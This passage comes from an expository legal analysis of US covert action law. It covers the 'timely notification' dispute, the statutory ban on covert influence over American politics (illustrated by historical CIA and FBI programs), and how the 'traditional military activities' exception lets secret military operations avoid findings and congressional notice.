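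The October change adds a significant risk of loss of life and probably goes beyond what the President approved in March. If the original finding covered only broadcasting equipment, he would need to issue a new or amended finding for the weapons and notify Congress. If he restricts the October notice to the eight, it has its own 180-day limit, which expires on 8 April 2028. If he renewed the restriction on the March finding on 28 August, he must renew it again or lift it by 24 February 2028.

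If the CIA delivers the transmitter at 9:15 p.m., before the White House has told anyone in Congress, the emergency rule still allows the President 48 hours to complete the finding. But he must now also inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The statute does not specify a number of days.

### How late is "timely"?

The dispute over "timely notification" grew out of Reagan's months of silence to Congress about the arms sales to Iran. The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) concluded that he had not broken the law.

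In the opinion, the department interpreted the Constitution's grant of executive power to the President as broad authority over foreign relations, including secret diplomacy and intelligence operations. It relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), where the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. The department argued that any ambiguity in a statute touching this authority should be resolved in the President's favor, to avoid a constitutional conflict. "Timely" is ambiguous, especially beside the stricter phrase "fully and currently informed" elsewhere in the same law. The department concluded that notice was timely if the President gave it as soon as he judged that disclosure would not interfere with the operation's success. This left him "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

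The department's last argument, and the weakest part of the opinion, was that permission to withhold prior notice would be meaningless if the President had to report before the operation was over. A delay of two or three days could be very valuable to a President trying to rescue hostages, even if the wider operation continues for a year. On the department's reading, Congress might have to wait longest to hear about the longest operations, which most need supervision.

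The opinion also quotes evidence against its own position. During the 1980 debate Senator Walter Huddleston, who sponsored the bill, said the President might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but could not claim it to withhold timely notice. President Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, had testified that the executive should generally tell Congress about long-running activities when they begin. The department replied that Turner had said only "generally", and that the views of individual legislators could not settle a constitutional dispute. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had written under urgent time pressure and had not tried to analyse all the arguments on both sides.

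The department applied the same argument to funding. It admitted that the clause on the CIA's contingency reserve, read literally, could require advance notice whenever the agency used intelligence funds for covert operations. But it called the clause clumsily drafted and argued that the President could draw on the reserve without telling Congress whenever he was entitled to delay notice of the operation itself.

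Lloyd Cutler, who had helped negotiate the 1980 law as Carter's White House counsel, disagreed with such a generous reading. In the press report *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, he said the law gave the President "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months". Congress had wanted prior notice, and included the phrase about timeliness as a backup in case a President did not give it.

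The congressional committee that investigated Iran-Contra recommended a fixed time limit, which, according to Cumming, led to the Senate's 48-hour bill of 1988. After that bill died in the House, senators asked the new Bush administration to disown the 1986 opinion. A May 1989 memorandum by Nicholas Rostow of the National Security Council staff, *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, describes a draft reply by William Barr, who then headed the Justice Department office that had written the opinion. Barr proposed to read the opinion much more narrowly than it was worded, as allowing delay only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, and only until those circumstances ended.

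In October 1989 Bush wrote to the leaders of the Senate committee that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases. Otherwise, he expected to notify Congress "within a few days" and would rely on his constitutional powers for any longer delay. He later sent a similar letter to the House committee. When he refused to sign the 1990 bill, he was objecting to the report's use of his phrase without exceptions, which he considered unconstitutional.

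In a letter to Senator Frank Murkowski, published by the National Security Archive, the White House expressed disappointment at having to deal with the question "yet another time". The 1991 conferees compromised by keeping the words "in a timely fashion" in the statute and printing Bush's letter in full in their report. They wrote that keeping the words did not mean they accepted the 1986 opinion, and that they believed the law meant notice within a few days. But they conceded that Congress could not take away a power the Constitution gave the President, and that only the courts could decide whether he had this one. The House passed the bill by 419 votes to 4 and the Senate by voice vote, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

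Bush (1991) signed the act on 14 August with a statement that interpreted the compromise in his own favor. He said he was pleased that Congress had accepted his letters without adding restrictions. He also said the act's disclosure requirements could not detract from his constitutional authority to withhold information whose release could significantly impair foreign relations or national security.

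Congress has the stronger case on what the statute means. It re-enacted the phrase after rejecting the Justice Department's interpretation, and Bush, who signed the law, had said that he would normally report within days. A later President who wanted to wait for months would therefore do better to claim a constitutional power than to rely on the word "timely". But neither side gave up its view of the Constitution, and Bush's letters described only his own intentions, which the statute does not oblige his successors to follow.

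### What the law leaves out

The intelligence committees may object to a finding, but section 3093 gives them no veto, so the President can proceed anyway, as he could under the 1980 law. A formal veto would probably be unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights only by passing a law and presenting it to the President. Bush cited that case when an intelligence bill required committee approval before he spent certain funds. He added that he did not foresee undertaking the funded activities without the committees' agreement, so their opposition could still influence him.

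Congress can also deny an operation funding by law without describing it in public. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which contains that year's intelligence authorization act, sets the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule. But denying funds takes a majority in both chambers and usually the President's signature, and a week-long operation will be over before Congress can vote.

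A finding has no expiry date. The 180-day rule can force the President to reconsider who may see a finding, but not whether the operation should continue. The section also doesn't require a new President to review or re-sign the findings he inherits. An operation can therefore continue under a determination that the current President never made, unless a significant change requires a new one.

The section also does not give the committees or anyone else a right to sue over a missing finding or a late notice, and it sets no penalty for either. The conferees said in 1991 that only the courts could resolve the constitutional question about notice, but they created no procedure for bringing it to court.

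Congress has not filled these gaps. After the 2010 and 2014 additions, the U.S. Code records only corrections to the section, the latest in December 2023, when Congress replaced the word "section" with "subsection" in the clause on late notice. No heading in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, mentions covert action. Nor does any heading in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate on 20 May 2026.

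## Why may covert action not be aimed at American politics?

Most of section 3093 of Title 50 sets out procedure. A President who signs a finding and tells the intelligence committees can order nearly any covert action that American law otherwise allows. Subsection (f), however, bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The ban has no emergency exception, and neither the President nor the committees can waive it. Congress enacted it in 1991 and has not changed it since.

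The idea behind the ban is much older. The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), a volume of its final report, quotes the National Security Act of 1947, which gave the CIA "no police, subpena, law enforcement powers, or internal security functions". Congress did not want a secret police. But the clause limited the agency's powers over people and did not mention propaganda, so a CIA officer could secretly pay for a magazine article without policing anyone.

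Ronald Reagan's *Executive Order 12333* of 1981 regulates "special activities", the executive branch's term for covert action, which Gerald Ford had already used in a 1976 order. Reagan's definition excludes activities intended to influence politics, opinion, policy or the media in the United States. The 1991 clause lists the same targets, so it was probably based on the order. But the order only excluded such operations from the special activities it allowed the CIA to carry out, whereas Congress prohibited them.

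### The student association

In the early 1950s, American students wanted to compete with Soviet-backed groups at international youth conferences but had no money. The State Department and Congress both refused to fund the National Student Association. In 1952 the State Department sent the association's officers to the CIA, which secretly paid for its international work for the next fifteen years. Within the association, only the president and the vice president for international affairs knew. Each year the CIA briefed the newly elected leaders and had them agree to secrecy.

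The CIA said it was helping students express their own views, and the Church Committee accepted that this seemed to be its main intention. But the agency also began to use the students. It sponsored more than 250 Americans to attend youth festivals in Moscow, Vienna and Helsinki, where they had assignments such as observing Soviet security practices. It told one student to buy a piece of Soviet-made equipment. It also used summer seminars in the United States to identify future leaders of the association and promote them for elected office. Even if the CIA did not want to change American politics, it was interfering in the elections of an American organization.

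The CIA hid the money by passing it through real and invented foundations. The committee looked at 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966, excluding the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money.

The arrangement collapsed in February 1967, after one of the association's leaders told *Ramparts* magazine about it. President Lyndon Johnson appointed three officials to investigate, led by Nicholas Katzenbach of the State Department and including the CIA's own director, Richard Helms. Katzenbach later testified that Johnson also wanted to head off a full congressional investigation. The group recommended that no federal agency secretly fund the country's educational or private voluntary organizations, and Johnson adopted this as policy on 29 March.

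The Church Committee found that the CIA had not violated the policy but thought the policy was too narrow. Before the deadline for ending support, the agency gave some organizations large advances, enough in some cases for two more years. It also took the rule to cover institutions but not the people who worked in them. In 1976 it was still secretly using several hundred academics at more than 100 American colleges and related institutes, mostly for leads and introductions. Johnson had not put the policy in an executive order, and Congress had not made it law.

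### Operation CHAOS

The CIA reacted to the *Ramparts* story by compiling reports on the magazine's staff. An officer who worked on them had begun a computer index of people in the "New Left" and was chosen to run a new group that Helms set up in August 1967. Johnson had been pressing Helms to find out whether foreign governments were behind the riots and antiwar protests. The group's work became known as Operation CHAOS.

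*Special Operations Group* is a chapter of the report by the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed in 1975 under his vice president, Nelson Rockefeller. It found that over six years the CIA's Operation CHAOS compiled about 13,000 files, including files on 7,200 American citizens, and indexed the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations. Its analysts kept almost everything. They opened a file on the publisher Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, and then clipped reviews of a sexually explicit film the company had released.

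The CIA repeatedly reported that it could find no significant foreign connection with the unrest. The White House, under Johnson and then Richard Nixon, responded by demanding that the agency look harder. Most CHAOS agents worked abroad, but the CIA used three to collect information on domestic groups. It asked one to get close to the organizers of the "May Day" demonstrations in Washington in 1971. An agent from a related project, who was building a left-wing background for a later mission abroad, became an adviser to a congressional campaign and for a time reported to CHAOS on what happened behind the scenes.

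The CIA ended the operation in March 1974. That December, the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed the agency's domestic spying in the *New York Times*. DeVine considers the article instrumental in arousing public interest in what the intelligence agencies were doing.

The commission concluded that some of CHAOS's domestic activities had "unlawfully exceeded" the CIA's authority under the 1947 Act. Subsection (f) would probably not have prohibited them, because CHAOS mainly collected intelligence, which does not count as covert action. Even the campaign adviser was apparently building a cover story, not trying to affect the vote.

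### Propaganda that came home

The CIA's work with journalists and publishers is closer to what Congress prohibited in 1991. The Church Committee reported that in early 1976 the agency had secret relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American media organizations, and paid about half of them. More than a dozen American news organizations and publishers had earlier provided cover for its agents abroad, a few without knowing it.

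On 11 February 1976 the CIA's new director, George H. W. Bush, announced that the agency would stop paying or contracting with correspondents accredited to American news organizations. The rule did not cover freelance writers or unaccredited staff, and fewer than half of the CIA's 50 relationships with American journalists and media employees were due to end under it. Bush later signed, as President, the law banning covert action aimed at American politics.

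The agency had also produced, subsidized or sponsored well over a thousand books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. E. Howard Hunt, who managed its contacts with American publishers in the late 1960s and later helped organize the Watergate break-in, doubted that the English-language books had much effect abroad. He testified that many foreign readers did not know English and that "we had a bilateral agreement with the British that we wouldn't propagandize their people". No such agreement protected Americans, and CIA records from 1967 describe certain books on China that "circulate principally in the U.S. as a prelude to later distribution abroad". At least once, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed one of its books in the *New York Times*.

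After the student scandal, Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, prohibited the agency from publishing books, magazines or newspapers in the United States, but he called domestic "fallout" from foreign publications "inevitable and consequently permissible". The committee found plenty of such fallout. More than 30 American newspapers subscribed to a CIA-owned news service in Europe, although the agency told a senior official at the major dailies who controlled it. During the CIA's propaganda campaign against Salvador Allende in 1970, a cable summary reported that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had also carried items from the campaign.

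In 1974 and 1975 the CIA gave $170,000 a year to support the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had helped create. The Vietnamese embassy sent the institution's magazine to American readers, including the offices of every member of Congress, and the institution sponsored part of a visit to Vietnam by a group of congressmen. The CIA's records contained no sign that it meant to propagandize Americans. Even so, its money helped shape what legislators read about a war they had to decide whether to keep funding.

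CIA officers who used "black propaganda", which appears to come from an unfriendly source, had to warn other agencies if it might mislead senior American officials. The committee found no equivalent procedure for protecting Congress or the public.

### Secret influence outside the covert action law

The FBI's COINTELPRO, a set of programs from 1956 to 1971, was aimed at Americans from the start. The bureau used methods such as anonymous letters and informers to disrupt groups ranging from the Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan to civil rights and antiwar organizations. COINTELPRO was only part of a much larger domestic intelligence system. Alpha History, a teaching site, reproduces Church Committee figures showing that FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of which it opened in 1972.

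The FBI's COINTELPRO was secret and meant to influence American politics, but subsection (f) would not apply to it because it was not aimed at conditions abroad. The limits on the FBI come from the Constitution, criminal law and the Justice Department's own rules. Still, the bureau used foreign influence as a reason to investigate domestic politics. It considered one of Martin Luther King's advisers a foreign "agent of influence". The Church Committee thought officials had stretched the concept of "foreign subversion" so far that they should abandon the term.

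The State Department's Office of Public Diplomacy for Latin America and the Caribbean is a harder case. The Reagan administration set it up in 1983 to win public and congressional support for its policy in Central America. Most of its work was open, but *B-229069* (1987), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, describes several occasions when the public diplomacy office hid its role.

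On 11 March 1985 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article about Nicaragua's military build-up by John Guilmartin, a history professor at Rice University. The newspaper did not tell its readers that he was a paid consultant to the office, or that the office's staff had "worked extensively" on the article. Two days later the office sent the White House director of communications a memorandum on five "white propaganda" operations, including the article. It wrote of the article, "Officially, this office had no role in its preparation." Another consultant was drafting opinion articles for Nicaraguan opposition leaders to sign, and the office was using an intermediary to arrange one leader's visits to news organizations.

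The auditors concluded that the office had engaged in "prohibited, covert propaganda". They applied a sentence in the State Department's annual funding law that barred the department from spending money on propaganda Congress had not authorized. They could not determine how much the office had misspent and advised against trying to recover it. They found no violation of a separate criminal law against lobbying with public funds, and knew of no prosecutions under that law.

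A year later the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee went further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Cites Covert Contra Propaganda* (1988). They concluded that CIA covert operations specialists and military experts in psychological operations had run the campaign, using the State Department office as cover. The staff accused the operatives of going far beyond their legal authority but did not name any law they had broken.

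### What the ban covers

Subsection (f) bans only operations meant to influence both conditions abroad and politics or public opinion in the United States. It does not ban operations aimed only at foreigners, or those aimed only at Americans, which are not covert action.

The Nicaragua campaign could fall on either side of that line. If its purpose was to win votes in Congress, it was a domestic campaign. But those votes were also a means of arming the Contras, so someone could describe it as an attempt to change military conditions in Nicaragua while hiding the government's role. That would make it a covert action, which the law would now prohibit. This reading is a stretch, since it could turn many arguments about foreign policy into covert action. Without it, though, the ban would not cover a campaign that closely resembles what it prohibits.

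The intent requirement leaves a larger gap. An officer who plants a story in a foreign newspaper may know that American papers will probably pick it up. He can still say he foresaw American readers but did not intend to influence them, which is roughly what FitzGerald's rule allowed. The books on China would be harder to defend, because the CIA expected them to circulate mainly among Americans first.

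William Colby, the CIA's director, had adopted a stricter rule in 1973, prohibiting activities that carried "a risk of influencing domestic public opinion", even indirectly. The agency was nevertheless funding the Vietnamese magazine within a year or so. Taken literally, Colby's rule would have ended most foreign propaganda because, as a former senior CIA official told the Church Committee, nobody can confine information to the country where he plants it. The official thought the United States would be foolish to give up such operations. Congress may have chosen a test based on intent for that reason, but that test depends on what the agency's own officers were thinking.

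### What a prohibition adds

Subsection (f) does not set a penalty or say who should enforce it. The rule that a finding may not authorize a breach of any statute still gives it some force, because an operation without a valid finding should also be barred from spending money. But the intelligence committees would have to recognize the violation, and officials are unlikely to tell them that an operation is meant to influence American politics.

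The ban matters because the other checks depend on it. If an agency secretly shapes what the committees and voters think, the committees cannot judge its operations and voters cannot judge Congress. Notifying the committees would not solve this problem. Even if they had approved the Vietnamese magazine in advance, the rest of Congress would still have received it without knowing who was paying for it.

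The record of the 1947 clause is the best available evidence of how a flat prohibition affects an agency, and during CHAOS that record was mixed. In March 1968 Helms rejected a plan to recruit agents inside the peace and Black Power movements in the United States because it appeared to exceed the CIA's jurisdiction. Yet in February 1969, under pressure from two Presidents, he exceeded the limit himself by sending Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger a study of student protest with a section on Americans. He admitted in his covering note that this was "not within the charter of this Agency".

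Some of his subordinates held to it more firmly. One division wanted nothing to do with CHAOS, and in 1971 a group of mid-level managers questioned in writing whether it was proper. The operation continued anyway, and nothing indicates that anyone consulted the CIA's general counsel about it. The objectors had a legal reason to refuse, but the law provided no one outside the agency for them to tell.

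The Church Committee did not recommend a law against the CIA's secret use of academics, partly because it had doubts about unenforceable bans. It did want Congress to prohibit political assassination, attempts to subvert democratic governments, and support for security forces that systematically violate human rights. Section 3093 includes none of these prohibitions. Influencing Americans is the only purpose it bars the President from approving.

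## Which secret military operations escape the covert action rules?

The rules on findings, notice and domestic influence do not apply to "traditional" military activities or "routine support" for them, so which operations are exempt depends heavily on how broadly lawyers interpret those two phrases.

The statute does not define either phrase. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the negotiators from both chambers explained them in the reports that accompany bills. Between July 1990 and July 1991, the explanation of "traditional military activities" went through three versions, while the phrase itself stayed the same.

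### Three versions in a year

The first version of the exception is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities*, a report of 10 July 1990. By Chesney's account, the committee wanted the exception to cover almost every use of uniformed forces, from declared war to hostage rescues and the capture of terrorists abroad, but it assumed that the United States would acknowledge such operations when they took place. The President would need a finding if the government used troops who could not be identified as American and did not intend to acknowledge their role. Chesney points out that this limit made the exception redundant, because an operation the government intends to acknowledge is not covert action.

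Senior Pentagon officials objected to the bill because they feared it would extend the definition of covert action to several activities that neither they nor Congress had treated that way. These were deception operations, some peacetime psychological operations, some preparations for possible military operations, and parts of some counterintelligence work.

In October 1990 the House and Senate negotiators met part of this objection in a conference report. They agreed that an activity the United States acknowledges is not covert action, even if it misleads an enemy about American plans. The navy could, for example, hold an open exercise off the wrong coast to draw an enemy's troops there. They also accepted that some unacknowledged operations could be traditional military activities. Military personnel had to carry these out under an American commander, during or immediately before a larger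 operation that the United States would acknowledge. The negotiators would judge anything done "well in advance" by whether it was routine support.

President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the bill in November, mainly because of its clause on requests to third parties. Chesney notes that Bush also worried the definition might interfere with "the historic missions of the armed forces".

When talks between the White House and the committees resumed in early 1991, the United States was at war with Iraq, which probably made the administration more sensitive to what the definition might cover. By April the leaders of the House committee no longer expected an agreement and moved ahead with a bill that did not define covert action. The Senate committee kept negotiating and settled with the White House a few weeks later. The main change was to drop the requirement that the secret activity come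 immediately before the acknowledged operation.

### The test

The final version is in the conference report of July 1991, which the Senate Intelligence Committee also publishes. Under it, an unacknowledged operation is a traditional military activity if it meets these conditions:

- Military personnel carry it out under the direction and control of an American military commander.
- It precedes and relates to hostilities that are expected to involve American forces, or such hostilities are already under way.
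- If the hostilities are only anticipated, the President or the Secretary of Defense has approved both the activity itself and operational planning for the hostilities.
- The American role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government intends to acknowledge it.

The last condition is what remains of the committee's original view. It lets the government hide part of an operation if it will acknowledge the whole. The Senate Intelligence Committee's June 1991 report went further, repeating that the committee did not regard the use of unidentifiable troops as traditional where there was "no intent to acknowledge" American involvement. The conferees left that passage out a month later, but their condition about the overall operation leads to much the same result. They also added the words "and related to", so an activity does not qualify merely because a war follows it.

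The word "traditional" adds little to this test. The committee said the word meant customary practice, but in discussing counterintelligence it added that a new technique did not need an exact precedent. A military lawyer therefore has to ask about command, hostilities and acknowledgement, but does not have to find a similar operation from an earlier war.

The level of approval required depends on whether hostilities have begun. When hostilities are only anticipated, a regional commander cannot order an unacknowledged operation on his own. This rule is milder than the one for covert action, because the Secretary of Defense's approval is enough and nobody has to send it to Congress. For hostilities already under way, the conferees did not require approval from anyone above the military commander. The Pentagon sometimes imposes a stricter rule on itself through its execute orders.

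### Routine support

The exception for routine support matters mostly when a military operation is only a possibility. The committee recognized that the armed forces might need to prepare secretly in a country where no hostilities were under way or anticipated. The CIA and other agencies can also provide routine support. The support can qualify even if the operation never takes place, as long as the government would have acknowledged the operation.

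In its reports of 1990 and 1991 the committee gave examples on both sides of the line. It considered the following to be routine:

- giving false documents, foreign currency, maps or special radios to people who will take part in the operation;
- hiding weapons or communications equipment in the target country;
- renting or buying property, or obtaining vehicles, from people who do not know what they are for.

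It considered these to be more than routine, so that they would need a finding:

- recruiting or training foreigners with access to the target country to support American forces;
- secretly persuading people in the target country to act in a certain way if the operation goes ahead;
- influencing public opinion there while hiding the American role;
- influencing officials of a third country without their government's knowledge.

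The difference is whether Americans act alone or enlist foreigners. In the 1990 report, which DeVine quotes, the committee reasoned that recruiting or influencing foreigners raises the risk until it poses "a substantial policy issue". Such work also begins to influence events abroad, whatever happens to the military operation. A buried radio doesn't influence events and carries less risk. If someone finds it, the United States is embarrassed, but no foreign recruit faces arrest for treason.

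The conferees wanted lawyers to judge each agency's part separately. If the armed forces carry out an acknowledged operation, the CIA's unattributable support for it might still be covert action. This stops an intelligence agency from avoiding the covert action rules by joining a military operation.

The Pentagon has never adopted the committee's distinction. DeVine reports that only the Senate committee has definitively treated support that is more than routine as covert action, and that the Pentagon does not use the phrase. The Pentagon calls such work "operational preparation of the environment" and treats it as a traditional military activity.

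### Planning for wars that may never happen

The Pentagon defines operational preparation of the environment as activities in "likely or potential operational areas" that set the conditions for a mission. Examples include scouting a target at close range and building up infrastructure in the area. An officer can describe a very wide range of activities this way, because the area only has to be a potential site of operations.

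The planning branch of the 1991 test lets the label cover more operations. The conferees defined "anticipated" hostilities by two approvals, one for the activity and one for operational planning, so the hostilities need not be close. Chesney shows that the second approval can come early. The armed forces sometimes plan during a crisis, but they normally plan for contingencies, situations that might one day call for military force. The Secretary of Defense lists these in annual guidance, and staff officers then write plans for them, including for wars that nobody thinks likely. An approval of operational planning may therefore already exist for a country with which the United States is at peace.

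Chesney thinks that this branch covers a great deal of counterterrorism. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush told Congress that the war on terror would not end until every terrorist group "of global reach" had been defeated. Chesney writes that it would be surprising if nobody had authorized planning against groups beyond those Congress had authorized the President to fight. He infers this from the speech, since the plans are secret.

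The best public evidence comes from the House Intelligence Committee. In a 2009 report, it complained that the Pentagon applied the label "operational preparation of the environment" "where the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". It said officials decided case by case whether an operation was an intelligence activity, without clear guidelines. The committee said it often did not get to examine these operations, and that the defense committees could not be expected to oversee matters outside their jurisdiction. In 2016 it complained again, this time also about the labels "battlespace awareness" and "situational awareness", and told the Pentagon to "err on the side of inclusivity" when deciding what to disclose.

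The committee's 2009 complaint was mostly about secret intelligence gathering, which needs no finding under any label. The label avoided the duty to keep the intelligence committees informed. The complaint does not establish that the Pentagon was also relabelling sabotage or secret political influence, so it is narrower evidence than Chesney implies when he suggests that, if the complaint is accurate, the planning branch has "run riot".

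Cumming reported in 2011 that some observers believed certain Pentagon counterterrorism activities since 2001 might meet the definition of covert action, while the Pentagon maintained that it conducted none. The two sides may have agreed about what soldiers were doing and disagreed only about how to classify it. If every unacknowledged operation counts as preparation for a possible war, then none counts as covert action, and the Pentagon's statement is true by definition.

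### Four operations

Suppose the Secretary of Defense has approved planning for a war with a hostile coastal country. The United States is at peace with that country and would openly acknowledge its part in any war.

Two years before any fighting, American soldiers posing as traders might rent a warehouse near the main port and fill it with trucks and radios. This would be routine support, almost exactly as the committee described it, and would need neither a finding nor the Secretary's personal approval. If the owner works out who his tenants are and accepts extra rent to keep quiet, lawyers could disagree about whether the support is still routine. Some could argue that the soldiers are still only renting a building, others that they are now paying a foreigner who knowingly helps the American military, which the committee regarded as more than routine.

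A year later, with the Secretary's approval, the same soldiers bribe border guard officers to open a crossing if American troops arrive. A lawyer for the Senate committee would say that this is recruitment of foreigners and needs a finding. A Pentagon lawyer would answer that the hostilities are "anticipated" because the Secretary has approved both the bribes and the planning for them. The bribery would then be a traditional military activity, and it wouldn't matter whether it was also routine support.

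The Pentagon lawyer can rely on the conferees' definition of "anticipated". But the conferees added that whether activities "well in advance of a possible or eventual" operation escape the covert action rules would depend in most cases on whether they were routine support. The committee's lawyer has the better argument. Recruiting foreigners for a possible war will nearly always relate to some plan, so on the Pentagon's reading the Secretary could replace the President's finding with his own approval whenever he liked. Still, "in most cases" allows exceptions, and Chesney reads the 1991 bargain as giving the executive branch this freedom.

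Now suppose commandos destroy a radar station a few hours before an air campaign that the President will announce on television, and leave evidence that points to local rebels. The government never intends to admit the sabotage. It would be covert action under the July 1990 version but a traditional military activity under both later versions, because it is part of an operation that the United States will acknowledge.

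This case becomes difficult only if the President cancels the air campaign after the commandos have destroyed the radar station. The sabotage remains lawful without a finding, because the committee wrote that the test is the government's intention when it undertakes the activity. A lawyer could still argue that, with no larger operation left to acknowledge, the sabotage is an unacknowledged attack on a country at peace with the United States. The result is uncomfortable, since the President might then have a strong reason to keep denying the sabotage.

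In the fourth operation, a special operations team kills a member of a terrorist group in another country, where the United States is not openly fighting. The United States is openly at war with the group elsewhere, but it does not intend to admit this killing. One lawyer would argue that the exception applies because the killing is part of ongoing, public hostilities with the group. Another would argue that the acknowledged war is in a different country, so this is a separate operation that the United States means to hide entirely.

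Neither lawyer can settle the matter from the reports, because the conferees did not say whether hostilities have geographic limits. Chesney also finds it often unclear which groups count as part of the enemy, who belongs to them, and when hostilities have ended. The meaning of "hostilities" is itself in dispute. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its drone strikes and other support in Libya's civil war were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. If the word had the same narrow meaning here, fewer secret operations would escape the covert action rules.

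The approval rules are also weakest for the fourth operation. If the first lawyer is right, the 1991 test lets a military commander order the killing without asking the Secretary or the President, even though the Secretary had to approve bribing a few border guards. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees after certain lethal operations, but that requirement does not specify who must approve them.

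### Should approval follow command or risk?

Wall argues that whether a secret operation escapes the covert action rules depends on who gives the orders. He considers an operation under military command, with an execute order from the Secretary of Defense, to be a military operation and not an intelligence activity. He calls attempts by congressional overseers to redefine military preparations as intelligence work "legally and historically unsupportable". He finds support in what Michael Hayden, a general who became director of the CIA, told senators in 2006: what the Pentagon and the CIA do may be "indistinguishable to the naked eye", though their authority comes from different places.

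Wall divides the other objections into questions of policy and questions of turf. Some people want to keep soldiers out of secret work to protect the military's reputation, or because soldiers out of uniform could lose prisoner-of-war protections. Others worry that the Pentagon's growing network of human sources will take money and missions from the CIA. Wall accepts that these concerns are real, and that spies from two agencies could accidentally expose each other. But he thinks executive branch managers should deal with these problems, and that none of them makes a military operation unlawful.

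The conferees, however, treated a military commander's control as necessary but not sufficient for an activity to count as traditional. If control were enough, they would not have needed the conditions about hostilities and acknowledgement. An execute order can show that a soldier acted with authority, but not that the United States intended to acknowledge the operation.

Chesney accepts much of Wall's description but, unlike Wall, concludes that approval should depend on an operation's risk to the country. Once the CIA and the military do the same things, classifying an operation as intelligence collection, covert action or military activity no longer shows how dangerous it is. The risk is greatest when American forces use lethal force in a country where the United States is not openly fighting, because that country may discover the operation and retaliate.

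At a minimum, Chesney would have Congress require the President or the Secretary of Defense to approve any lethal force in such a place, whichever agency uses it. He would prefer to extend this requirement to all unacknowledged military operations outside combat zones. These operations would be reported to the armed services committees, with an option to tell only a small group of members and the committees' chief lawyers.

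There are precedents for this. In the 1970s the intelligence committees and the executive branch agreed that the President would sign specific findings for operations with high risks, large costs or the potential to embarrass the United States, and a general finding would cover minor ones. The 1974 law made no such distinction, but the arrangement spared the President from reviewing small matters. More recently, Robert Gates told an interviewer that, as Secretary of Defense, he did not allow lethal action without first informing the President or getting his approval. He had the execute orders changed to reflect this. To avoid losing targets that appeared only briefly, officials discussed types of mission beforehand with the President, who could delegate the decision to strike.

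Gates's system suggests that Chesney's proposal is workable, but it also shows a weakness. A President who approves a type of mission in advance has not chosen the target, and broad findings have the same problem. Chesney admits in a footnote that the more an approval covers, the less it is worth. The Secretary's approval is also worth less than the President's, because the Secretary is not elected and may care more about the military's interests than about a diplomatic crisis that the State Department will have to manage.

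Others have tried to bring all unacknowledged military force under the covert action rules. The Senate committee took roughly this position in July 1990. In 2003 it tried again, seeking to extend its oversight to unacknowledged military operations outside countries where American forces were openly fighting. The *Washington Times* reported in its headline that the proposal would require a presidential finding, while Chesney describes it as a duty to report. The proposal failed after fierce opposition from the Pentagon and the armed services committees of both chambers.

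The argument for requiring a finding is that a foreign government will not care whether a soldier or a CIA officer blew up its radar station, so if the President has to approve the CIA's operation, he should have to approve the military's too. A practical objection is that armed forces at war carry out many small secret actions, and no President could consider each one. That objection is strong inside a war zone but weak for an unacknowledged raid in a country at peace with the United States, which should be rare enough for a President to consider. Chesney's version would cover that raid too, but it would let the Secretary approve it and send the notice to the armed services committees. He was probably trying to avoid the opposition that defeated the 2003 proposal.

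### Rules that no court enforces

The whole test comes from committee reports, which are not law because Congress votes on, and the President signs, only the text of a bill. A lawyer could therefore ignore the reports and give "traditional military activities" its ordinary meaning. Chesney rejects this argument for two reasons. First, the phrase has no clear ordinary meaning, since nobody can tell from the words alone whether secretly bribing border guards is traditional. Second, a court is unlikely ever to hear the question. Officials and committee staff will argue about it instead, and they will probably give most weight to the history of the 1991 bargain and to what both sides have done since.

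The reports have a different kind of authority because they record what the White House and the committees agreed to after, in the Los Angeles Times's words, "months of closed negotiations". A Pentagon lawyer who ignored them would be breaking a deal with people who can hold hearings and cut budgets. But the committees can enforce the deal only if they know about the operation. When Pentagon lawyers decide that something is a traditional military activity, the intelligence committees do not receive a finding, so they may never learn there was anything to dispute.

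The President did not fully accept the deal either. When Bush signed the bill in August 1991, he said that defining covert action had been unnecessary. He also implied, as Chesney reads him, that he would decide for himself "whether particular military activities constitute covert actions", including activities that prepare for operations. A later President could claim the same discretion and point out that the conferees' test is not in the statute.

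In their 1991 reports, the committee and the conferees both wrote that they did not mean to expand or narrow what people had previously understood as covert action. But it was unclear whether that understanding covered unacknowledged military operations. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on intelligence had extended the finding requirement from the CIA to every agency, and Chesney notes that this raised the question of whether all such military operations needed a finding. Officials were still arguing about it when Congress began to write the definition.

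In 2018, after years of argument within the executive branch over secret cyber operations, Congress specified by statute that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities.

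## What must the Pentagon tell Congress about its secret operations?

The President does not have to sign a finding for a secret operation that lawyers class as a traditional military activity. Since 2013, however, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about some of these operations.

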